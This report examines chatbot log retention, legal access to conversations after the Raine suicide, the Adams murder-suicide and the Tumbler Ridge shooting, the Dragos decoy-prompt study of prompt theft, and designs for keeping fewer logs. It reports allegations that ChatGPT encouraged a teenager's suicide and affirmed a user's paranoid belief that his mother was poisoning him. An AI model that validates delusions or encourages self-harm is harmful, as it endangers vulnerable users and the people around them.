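However, OpenAI told users in June 2025 that the saved data was under a legal hold, that it could be used only to meet legal obligations, and that only a small legal and security team could open it. If engineers searched millions of deleted chats for bad medical advice, OpenAI would be breaking that promise, and users could accuse it of misleading them. For European users, the GDPR would also require a separate legal basis for the new purpose. API customers could object that their contracts promised deletion after 30 days.

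The question hardly matters for the first 30 days, because the same API text may also be in the ordinary abuse-monitoring log, which safety staff can already use. It becomes important from day 31, because the copy under the hold may then be the only one left.

The case for access is much stronger when a person asks for her own deleted chat. A poisoned patient could consent to OpenAI retrieving hers, which would not normally affect anyone else's privacy. For a wider search, OpenAI could ask Wang to approve a narrow use, such as having software search for answers that recommend taking methotrexate daily and report only how many it finds. The publishers would have little reason to object as long as the original logs stayed intact.

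## Who can obtain the conversations after a death or a crime?

Relatives who can open a dead person's phone or account can usually read the saved conversations without asking anyone. Everyone else needs the company's agreement or a legal order.

| Route | Who can use it | What it can reach | Deleted and temporary chats |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user's device or a data export | Anyone with lawful access to the phone or account | Saved chats | Usually missing, though the device may hold traces |
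| Executor's request | The person managing the user's estate | What the company agrees to, or a court orders | Only if the company still has a copy |
| Civil discovery | The parties to a lawsuit | Relevant chats and the company's internal records | Only if the company still has a copy |
| Warrant | Police, with a judge's approval | The records the warrant describes | Only if the company still has a copy |
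| Emergency disclosure | Police, if the company chooses to help | What the company selects | Only if the company still has a copy |

If the person used another company's product, such as the pharmacy chain's assistant, relatives would probably have to start with that company rather than the model's provider.

### The Raine family had the chats

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide in April 2025. His parents searched his phone for an explanation and found his ChatGPT history. It was thousands of pages long, according to Legal Reader, and moved from schoolwork to his mental health. They sued OpenAI that August, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged his suicide.

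The parents didn't need OpenAI's help to bring the case. In their *First Amended Complaint*, they sue in their own names and as their son's "successors-in-interest", a California legal status that lets relatives pursue claims the dead person could have brought.

OpenAI also had Adam's chat history and drew the opposite conclusion from it. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025) reported the company's argument that a "full reading of his chat history" showed ChatGPT had not caused his death. OpenAI said ChatGPT had directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had described having suicidal thoughts years before he used it.

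Both sides' descriptions of the chats could be accurate. A model can recommend a helpline 100 times and still give dangerous answers in between. To judge the chats, a reader would need to see the order of the messages and what ChatGPT wrote after each warning. OpenAI said it had filed the transcripts under seal, which protected the family's privacy but kept outsiders from checking this.

The family's copy also couldn't show what happened inside OpenAI. In *Before Tumbler Ridge, Reporting Suggests OpenAI Made a Choice*, the parents' law firm, Edelson, restates their allegation that OpenAI's monitoring system repeatedly flagged Adam's messages. To find out whether any employee saw those flags, the parents would need the company's internal records, which they can get only through discovery.

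### The Adams estate had only some of them

In August 2025, Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his 83-year-old mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself in Greenwich, Connecticut. He had posted some of his ChatGPT conversations online. According to Fortune (2025), ChatGPT agreed in those chats that a printer in his home was a surveillance device and that his mother had tried to poison him. The public chats contain no specific discussion of him killing himself or his mother.

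The estate of Suzanne Adams sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2025. The estate believes later chats may show how ChatGPT pushed her son towards violence, according to dev.ua's *OpenAI refuses to release full ChatGPT chat history after user commits suicide*, which summarises reporting by the technology site Ars Technica. The estate says OpenAI refused to provide the full history. Particle.news' *Estate Sues OpenAI and Microsoft, Alleging ChatGPT Fueled Murder-Suicide* reports that OpenAI's reason was a separate confidentiality agreement, and that Ars Technica found no clear company policy on what happens to users' data after they die.

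The estate has a fair complaint about unequal access. Two weeks earlier, OpenAI had argued in the Raine case that people should judge ChatGPT on the full history. If only the company has that history, it can quote the passages that help its defence, and the other side can't check what came before or after them.

But Adams's estate was asking for her son's conversations. An executor acts for the person whose estate they manage, so Adams's executor can't consent to disclosure on her son's behalf. The executor of his estate would be in a stronger position.

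Even a user's executor may not have an automatic right to the chats. The Stored Communications Act, a 1986 US federal law, generally bars companies that carry or store messages for the public from disclosing their content unless an exception applies, such as the user's consent. In a 2017 case about a dead man's Yahoo email account, the highest court in Massachusetts held that the people managing his estate could consent for him. The ruling allowed Yahoo to disclose the emails but did not by itself require it to.

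Most US states have adopted a model law on access to digital property after death. Under this law, an executor can generally obtain the content of a dead person's electronic communications only if that person had agreed to it, for example in a will, or if a court orders it. A company must normally hand over other digital files unless the user had forbidden it. It is unsettled which rule covers conversations with a chatbot. Few 16-year-olds have a will, so if a teenager dies and the parents can't unlock the phone, the answer could decide whether they ever see the chats.

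Edelson, which also represents the Adams estate, says many families don't realise they can access a relative's chat logs. The firm has an interest in finding new clients, and the Adams case shows how much that access depends on having the right password.

A family that asks for the chats and doesn't get them can sue and request them in discovery. The National Law Review concludes from the New York Times case that users' privacy will not automatically shield a company's logs. OpenAI removed names from the logs in that case, but this does not protect privacy when everyone knows whose chats they are. A court can instead limit who may read the chats, or black out passages about other people.

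### Police can use a warrant or accept what the company offers

Police often get chats from the suspect's own devices. US prosecutors charged a man with starting the January 2025 Palisades fire in Los Angeles. Officials said that evidence from his devices included a picture of a burning city that he had made with ChatGPT months before the fire. According to an investigator's affidavit, the man also asked ChatGPT soon after the fire began whether a person is at fault if their cigarettes start a fire. Investigators argued that he was trying to create evidence of an innocent explanation, but he could also have asked because he had caused a fire by accident and was frightened. He pleaded not guilty.

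Police normally need a warrant to get the text of conversations from a US provider. The warrant usually names an account, but in a 2025 child abuse investigation in Maine, federal agents knew only the prompts. The suspect had told an undercover agent about his use of ChatGPT and shared some of his prompts. The agents obtained a warrant requiring OpenAI to identify the user who had entered them. Forbes, which reported the warrant, said that OpenAI supplied a spreadsheet and that the agents had already identified the suspect in other ways. Such a request works only if the provider can search the text, and OpenAI's older chats are hard to search because they are compressed.

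The Stored Communications Act also allows a company to give police information without a warrant if it believes in good faith that somebody is in danger of death or serious injury. The Act doesn't require this, so the company's staff decide, as they did before the shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia.

### OpenAI's decisions before and after the Tumbler Ridge shooting

On 10 February 2026, 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, six of them children, and then herself. OpenAI had banned her ChatGPT account in June 2025 and had considered alerting the police, but decided that the case did not meet its threshold. *ChatGPT-maker OpenAI considered alerting Canadian police about school shooting suspect months ago* (AM 920 The Answer) describes that threshold as an imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others.

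British Columbia disputes that account of the decision. In a lawsuit filed in California, the province alleges that OpenAI's review team recommended telling the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP) and that the company's leaders refused (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history*). No court has tested the allegation. The chats could show how specific the threats were, but investigators would need the company's internal messages to establish who recommended what.

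After the shooting, OpenAI contacted the police itself. The RCMP confirmed this and said it was also examining electronic devices, according to *RCMP confirm police were contacted about Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT* (2026). Only after the police published Van Rootselaar's name did OpenAI discover that she had used a second account to get around its ban. It then told the police about that account, according to The Canadian Press' *OpenAI says Tumbler Ridge shooter evaded ban with second ChatGPT account* (2026). An investigator who had asked only for the banned account would have missed what she wrote in the second.

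OpenAI refused the British Columbia government's request for the chats. The province's privacy regulator, the OIPC, ordered the company to produce documents for the regulator's own investigation. The Canadian Press' *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting* (2026) reported in late October that OpenAI had asked the province's Supreme Court to review the order. The regulator says it demanded "certain documents", which may or may not include the conversations.

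OpenAI has also asked the California court to dismiss dozens of claims by victims and their families, arguing that a court in British Columbia should hear them. It says, among other reasons, that many witnesses and records are in the province, where a court could more easily compel people to provide evidence. That may be true of medical and school records, but the chats and the internal messages about the ban belong to OpenAI, which is based in San Francisco.

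### The ruling of 3 December 2026

By the autumn, the Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations were part of the court record in California, and OpenAI wanted them to stay secret. Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley ruled against OpenAI on 3 December and ordered their release on 8 December, according to The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026). Conversations about weapons and explosives will stay sealed for now, and the two sides have 14 days to discuss a narrow proposal for handling them.

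OpenAI had offered three legal reasons for secrecy:

- *The police investigation.* Corley replied that the RCMP had not asked her to seal anything.
- *British Columbia's privacy law.* She found OpenAI's reference to it vague. The province itself opposed sealing, and nobody there had claimed a privacy interest in the month or more since the parties filed their requests.
- *The Stored Communications Act.* She found that OpenAI had failed to show that the Act applies to ChatGPT.

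She also thought a blanket seal was especially inappropriate because the press had already reported many of the chats. The magazine Mother Jones had published two articles about them that autumn, the second of which relied on unnamed sources.

The plaintiffs also asked Corley to black out possible sexual content involving a minor, and she refused. A central issue in the lawsuits is how ChatGPT responded to a user who said she was a minor with mental health problems, so blacking out those answers would have removed some of the evidence.

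Her finding on the Stored Communications Act could matter well beyond this case, but it is narrow. She decided that OpenAI had not made its argument, in a dispute about whether the public could read documents already before the court. Another judge could hear a fuller argument and disagree. The Act is hard to apply to ChatGPT because Congress wrote it with services such as email in mind, where a company carries a message from one person to another. When someone types a question into ChatGPT, the company that stores the message also runs the system that answers it.

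If courts decide that the Act does not cover chatbots, families will find it easier to get a relative's chats, because a company could no longer cite the Act to refuse. Executors might also benefit from the model law's more generous rule, because that law largely follows the federal definition of a communication. But users would lose the main federal rule that stops a provider from voluntarily giving private messages to outsiders, and would depend more on the company's promises and on state law.

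Canada may instead require companies to alert the authorities sooner. Philippe Dufresne, the federal privacy commissioner, said the shooting raised the question of when organisations must tell the authorities about a risk, and that Parliament might amend the law, according to Narcity's *OpenAI failed to respect privacy laws, probe finds*. OpenAI has promised to strengthen its rules for contacting the police and set up a direct contact for Canadian police.

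### Which deleted chats could still exist?

A data export or an unlocked phone usually shows only what is still in the account's history. To recover deleted or temporary chats, investigators depend on copies that OpenAI normally erases within 30 days. The preservation order in the New York Times case suspended that deletion from 13 May to 26 September 2025.

Adam Raine died on 11 April 2025. If he had deleted a chat that day, OpenAI would normally have erased it by 11 May, two days before the preservation order. Soelberg died in August, while the order was in force. If he deleted any chats that summer from an ordinary consumer account, OpenAI should still have them. Because the company said it could use that data only to meet legal obligations, the Adams estate would probably need a court order to get them.

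The preservation order would also have covered chats that Van Rootselaar deleted around the time of the ban in June 2025, but not those she deleted from her second account in 2026. Saving these later chats depended on how quickly OpenAI stopped its normal deletion. On 21 February, British Columbia's premier said police were seeking orders to preserve evidence held by social media and AI companies, Global News reported. If OpenAI had waited until that day to stop deletion, it could have been sure of saving temporary chats only from 22 January onwards. A hold on the day of the shooting would have reached back to 11 January.

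Federal law lets US police require a provider to keep the records it already has for 90 days, and then for another 90, while they apply for a warrant to read them. Relatives have no equivalent power. Their best option is to write to the company immediately, name the account, and warn that they may sue, because a credible threat of a lawsuit triggers the company's duty to preserve evidence.

### What can one person's conversations show?

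A complete set of chats can show when the user first mentioned violence or self-harm, how the model replied, and whether its answers got worse as the conversations grew longer. It can also correct a misleading excerpt. The chats alone can't establish that the model caused a death, because they record little of the person's illness, family and circumstances.

These records also don't show how often a model behaves the same way with other people. Adam Raine's history would read the same whether ChatGPT had given similar answers to ten other teenagers or to 10,000. Counting lawsuits doesn't help much, because each was filed after somebody died and a family or government found a reason to suspect the chatbot. People who received the same answers and came to no harm rarely sue. OpenAI's estimates of crisis conversations don't show the frequency either, because they count users in distress rather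 than bad replies.

Investigators can still learn what to look for from one person's chats. If the provider still has other conversations, it could search a random sample of them for answers similar to a harmful one, using that answer's wording, its date and the model version.

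## What does keeping more records cost, and could less be kept?

Stored conversations can leak, and several sets did in 2026. A provider could expose far less text by keeping only a small random sample, which is enough to estimate how common a fault is. But investigators need fuller records to identify everyone who received a harmful answer, even if the provider keeps them only briefly or the customer holds them instead.

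Disk space is a small part of the cost of keeping more records, and protecting the text is harder than storing it. If a request and its answer took up 10 kilobytes on average, a billion of them would fill 10 terabytes, which a company could store for a few hundred dollars a month at ordinary cloud prices.

### Two million prompts with decoy secrets

Between July and November 2026, the industrial cybersecurity company Dragos sent about two million prompts to widely used AI services. Each contained canary tokens, decoy secrets that raise an alarm when someone uses them. *Three breaches, endless leaks* (Moore, 2026) reported three breaches at providers, theft of prompts, and companies that ignored zero data retention (ZDR) settings.

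The decoys included web links and keys to Amazon's cloud. According to KBY Technologies' *Dragos Canary Prompts Found Theft at Three AI Providers*, the keys were real but led only to empty accounts that logged every action. Dragos could trace any use of a decoy to the exact prompt that contained it, and to the model and privacy setting involved.

In the largest breach, Dragos sent a couple of hundred keys to one provider during a few short periods in late October. The attacker stole every request from those periods and tried some of the keys within hours. The earliest breach began in mid-July, and none of the three providers knew about the thefts until Dragos told them (The Hacker News, 2026, *OpenRouter Drops 3 Providers After Researchers Catch Months of Prompt Theft*). The providers were handling real customers' requests at the same time, so the attackers almost certainly copied those too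 (Constantin, 2026, *Dragos planted 2m secrets in AI prompts and caught 3 hacked providers*).

These thefts are weaker evidence against keeping logs than they first appear. In the largest breach, some stolen keys came from requests that the provider had rejected before any model ran, so Dragos infers that the attacker was copying requests as they arrived. If so, the attacker didn't need stored logs, and deleting them faster would not have protected anyone. Some requests stolen in the other two breaches carried a ZDR flag, but that doesn't prove those providers had stored them, because an attacker could have copied them before the providers discarded them.

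Dragos has separate evidence of broken promises. Systems at a Chinese AI lab it does not name opened the secret links in more than half of the prompts sent to the lab's models, and in about two-thirds of those marked "no data collection" or ZDR. This shows that the lab used the prompts for something besides answering them. It doesn't prove that the lab kept them, because a system can open a link immediately without storing the prompt.

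Another finding is harder to explain if nothing was stored. Twenty-four days after Dragos sent one prompt, somebody posted the secret link from that prompt in a chat on Feishu, a Chinese workplace app. Six devices in Beijing and Shanghai opened the link within two minutes. Dragos had told the provider only the link's first eight characters, so Dragos concluded that the person had a stored copy of the full prompt. A log that contained only links would also explain how the person had the full link.

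The Chinese AI company MiniMax, which may or may not be the lab in the Dragos study, has described a log of that kind. Its security monitoring extracted links from some requests forwarded by other companies, including ZDR requests, and automatically opened some of the links, according to *Data processing incidents at the inference providers behind OpenRouter* (2026). MiniMax has since deleted the links from its security logs. This protects the people who sent them, but unless MiniMax kept another copy, it also removed the best record of whose links it had collected.

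### What OpenRouter changed

The gateway OpenRouter responded on 22 November. It announced in *Data Processing Incidents on Inference Providers* (2026) that it had removed three providers from its service, withdrawn ZDR eligibility from 125 endpoints and notified all potentially affected customers. The research had found no breach of OpenRouter itself.

OpenRouter removed some of the 125 endpoints only as a precaution, so Dragos did not catch all 125 breaking their providers' promises. Neither company has named the providers, so the three that OpenRouter dropped may not be the three that attackers breached.

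OpenRouter now plans to run similar tests continuously and to check whether providers forward requests to other companies. Such tests can catch a provider breaking its promise, but they would miss a company that stores every prompt and never touches the secrets inside. Passing them therefore doesn't confirm that a provider is keeping its promise, and Dragos's three breaches are a minimum. The study doesn't give a breach rate for the whole industry, and one lab's conduct is not evidence that OpenAI or Anthropic ignores ZDR.

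### Leaks of stored conversations

A leak at Together AI, which runs models for other businesses, is a clearer example of harm from storage. The company told customers in *Security event* that prompts from June and July 2026 had leaked. *Together AI Says Its Own Coding Agent Leaked Customer Prompts* (Faisal, 2026) explains that the company had saved samples of requests to three models in a private repository, for use in software testing. An AI coding agent then accidentally published a credential that opened the repository, and an intruder downloaded the samples.

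The intruder searched the samples for credentials to other services and tested the ones they found. Five were Dragos decoys, and Together AI was still checking whether any were real. If the company had deleted the samples after its tests, there might have been nothing to steal.

Together AI has since made zero data retention (ZDR) the default for new accounts. That is a sensible response to a leak, but it will probably reduce the share of traffic that investigators can examine the next time a model on its service develops a fault.

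Two other leaks happened that November. An intruder took the chat histories of 18 AI agents from an older system run by NEAR AI, a company that sells private access to models (NEAR AI, 2026). Fireworks AI, which runs models for businesses, disclosed a breach that exposed some chats from Notion AI, the assistant in a popular note-taking app (Ofonagoro, 2026).

These cases show that conversations were exposed, but there is much less evidence about what happened to the people in them. The best-documented misuse involved decoy keys. A patient who told a chatbot about an illness can't take that information back, unlike a company, which can replace a stolen key in minutes.

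Keeping no copy can also make a theft harder to investigate. If an attacker copies ZDR requests as they arrive, the provider may be unable to tell customers what the attacker took. Atlas Cloud, which resells MiniMax's models, asked customers to search their own prompts and outputs for passwords and private links, which only customers who had kept logs could do properly.

### Do people say less when they expect storage?

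The best-known evidence is a study by the legal scholar Jonathon Penney, which found that views of Wikipedia articles on terrorism-related subjects fell after the 2013 revelations about US government surveillance. It measured what people read when they feared the state was watching, so it is only a rough guide to what they would type into a chatbot.

Organisations have reacted more visibly. The ARC Prize Foundation, for example, declined to test Anthropic's models under the 30-day rule. If patients reacted the same way, those with embarrassing questions might use temporary chats or not ask at all. Longer retention could then leave investigators with more text but fewer of the conversations they most need.

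### Five ways to keep less

The table compares five designs. Those labelled "hypothetical" are illustrations built from existing practices, not proposals by the companies mentioned.

| Design | What it can show | Who must be trusted | Origin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short store, frozen after an incident | All five of the investigator's answers, but only for recent traffic | The provider, to freeze it promptly | Hypothetical: a short log plus a legal hold |
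| Random sample kept for longer | How often answers went wrong, with clues to the cause | The provider, to draw it fairly and protect it | Hypothetical: OpenAI's Private Retention includes a sample |
| Metadata and classifier results | How many requests were exposed, and from which accounts | The provider, to record them accurately | Existing practice under ordinary ZDR at Anthropic |
| Encrypted records opened under set conditions | Potentially all five answers | The people with the keys and the makers of the software | OpenAI's Private Retention and Tetali's proposal |
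| Customers required to keep logs | Potentially all five answers for each customer's own traffic | The customers | Hypothetical: an extension of Enterprise Frontier Safeguards |

#### A short store that the provider can freeze

Suppose a provider kept all ordinary traffic for seven days and stopped deletion as soon as someone declared an incident. When the doctor reported the methotrexate poisoning on 10 April, the oldest remaining records would be from 3 April. If the patient had asked about the dose on 20 March, her conversation would already have been deleted.

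The store would still be useful for counting. In the earlier example of 30 million requests, a freeze on day 45 would save 2.8 million readable ones. That is an observable share of 9%, compared with 40% for a 30-day log, but it is more than enough to estimate the fault's current rate among ordinary customers. The saved requests would not show whether the fault had been worse in its first month.

Keeping logs for only a short time works best for faults that people notice quickly. Anthropic took weeks or months to discover the 2025 Claude bugs and the break-ins during its cybersecurity tests, so the logs from the beginning of both would already have been deleted.

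The provider also has to be willing to declare an incident. If it withdraws the faulty version but waits a week to declare one, all the relevant text will be gone. An outside body, such as a health regulator, could have the power to order a freeze. Each freeze would need a time limit, or a series of minor incidents could turn a seven-day store into a permanent archive.

#### A random sample kept for longer

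A provider could delete most conversations quickly but keep a small random selection for a year or two. To work out how many it needs, suppose that a harmful behaviour occurs once in 10,000 requests. The chance of catching at least one case in *n* independent requests is:

1 − (1 − 1/10,000)ⁿ

Setting this to 95% gives:

n = ln(0.05) / ln(0.9999) ≈ 29,956

About 30,000 requests are therefore enough, provided reviewers recognise the behaviour. This is the rule of three used in reverse. If the provider handles a billion requests, it needs to keep only 0.003% of them.

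The number of requests kept matters much more than the percentage. Keeping 0.003% of the 30 million requests in the counting example would leave only 900. If 0.12% of requests led to harmful answers, that sample would have a one-in-three chance of containing none. A provider should therefore set a minimum number of requests to keep for each model version, and perhaps for each type of customer, instead of applying one percentage to everything.

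Catching one case also takes far fewer requests than measuring the rate accurately. If one request in 10,000 were a case, a sample of 30,000 would contain three on average. If reviewers found three, the 95% confidence interval for the total among a billion requests would run from about 21,000 to 292,000. To estimate the rate to within about 20% either way, they would need roughly 100 cases, or a million requests, which is still only 0.1% of the traffic.

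The sample would be most valuable if it included ZDR customers, because the uncertainty in the counting example came mainly from traffic nobody could read. Suppose the provider had kept a random 10,000 of all 30 million requests, and reviewers judged 12 of the answers harmful. The estimate would be 36,000 harmful answers, with a 95% confidence interval of about 18,600 to 62,900. In the counting example, the 12 cases came only from readable traffic, and the range was roughly 7,500 to 213,000, based on a guess that the rate in the unseen traffic was at most five times as high.

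But keeping even one request from a ZDR customer would break an ordinary ZDR promise, so the provider would need those customers to agree. If only some did, the sample would no longer represent them all. A customer might accept a tiny sample more readily than a 30-day log, especially if only software could read it.

A sample is a poor way to find victims. If a behaviour occurred once in every 10,000 requests, a billion requests would produce 100,000 harmful answers, and the sample would contain about three of them. The chance that the provider had kept any particular patient's request would be about one in 33,000.

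Rare but severe cases are even harder to catch. If a model encouraged violence in only 10 of the billion requests, a sample of 30,000 would have a 0.03% chance of including any of them. Even a 1% sample, or 10 million requests, would have only about a 10% chance.

Even if the sample included one of those requests, investigators might not understand it, because a dangerous reply may depend on 50 earlier messages or on a document that an agent opened the day before. The provider could sample whole conversations instead, but each would contain more private information, and messages from the same conversation are not independent evidence about the rate.

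Keeping only a sample of requests would greatly reduce what a thief could take from storage. A provider that receives a billion requests a month would have about a billion in a 30-day log. If it instead kept 30,000 from each month for two years, it would have 720,000, less than a thousandth as many. The sample would still need careful protection, since the text that leaked from Together AI was also only a sample.

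#### Metadata and classifier results

A provider that kept only these records could still ask the pharmacy chain and the hospital group to warn their patients, but it couldn't identify or count the wrong answers.

Under Private Safety Processing, OpenAI receives only what Axios called a "narrowly defined safety signal", so investigators would have to trust that the classifier had screened for the right thing.

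The provider also has to decide what counts as metadata. MiniMax said in its notice that its logs recorded only links and IP addresses. But a private link can open a confidential document. Request counts, model versions and times are much safer to keep because they contain nothing the user typed.

#### Encrypted records opened under set conditions

Encryption could let a provider keep everything longer without letting its staff browse it. OpenAI's Private Retention and Tetali's proposal both rely on software to analyse content that staff normally can't read.

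A provider could go further by dividing control of the key. Adi Shamir, a cryptographer, showed in 1979 how to split a secret among several people so that a chosen number of them must cooperate to recover it. Suppose the provider, a customer representative, a regulator, a patients' group and an independent auditor each hold one share, and any three can open the records. The key is hidden as the starting value of a curve:

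f(x) = key + ax + bx²

The numbers *a* and *b* are random, and each holder receives one point on the curve. Three points are enough to work out the whole curve and therefore the key. Two points reveal nothing about it, because a suitable curve exists for every possible key. (Real systems do this with whole numbers that wrap around at a fixed limit, as hours do on a clock.)

Each day's records could also have their own key, so that unlocking 20 March for an investigation would not unlock the rest of the year. When a day's retention window ended, the holders would destroy their shares of its key, and nobody could read that day's text again.

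The conditions for opening the records matter as much as the encryption. Retrieving one patient's conversation at her request would intrude on few other people, but counting wrong answers would require software to decrypt and search millions of conversations, even if it reported only a total. The holders should agree in advance which searches they would allow, because otherwise the records might expire before they decide.

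Encryption also protects stored text better than text that a model is processing. NEAR AI found that the intruder who got into one of its servers on 8 November could have observed requests as the server processed them, including requests in confidential mode. Splitting the key to an archive would not stop an attacker from reading requests during processing.

#### A duty on customers to log

A provider could offer ZDR only to customers who agreed to keep their own records. Enterprise Frontier Safeguards already has customers store conversations for monitoring, but a requirement to keep records for incident investigations would have to be more specific. For example, the contract could require customers to keep the full input and output and the name of the model that produced the output for a minimum period, and to answer questions about a fault by a deadline.

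With good records, the hospital group could investigate its own part of the incident, but it might edit or withhold conversations that made it look careless.

The provider could detect edits to a conversation without keeping the text. For each exchange it would store a hash, a short string of characters that changes completely if anyone alters a single word. If the hospital handed over a conversation, the provider could recompute the hash and check that it matched. Someone could guess a short answer such as "once a day" by trying likely phrases, so each hash would need to include a long random number that the hospital kept and the provider discarded. A hash would not help if the hospital had lost the conversation or refused to hand it over.

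Requiring logs would also create many separate stores of them, some at small companies with weak security. A dishonest company could misuse the logs it keeps. In the Dragos study, sellers on an AI marketplace offered models at the lowest prices, switched on request logging and collected customers' prompts. One person in France took passwords from two of the study's decoy prompts and tried by hand to log in with them.

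Customers may not know which companies handle their text. According to KBY Technologies, Dragos traced about 2,000 routes that requests took to a model and found a system it could not identify on several hundred of them. A logging duty should therefore name the company that must keep the record and forbid the others on the route from keeping one. Otherwise a patient's question about methotrexate could end up in several logs, and the hospital group might know about only its own.
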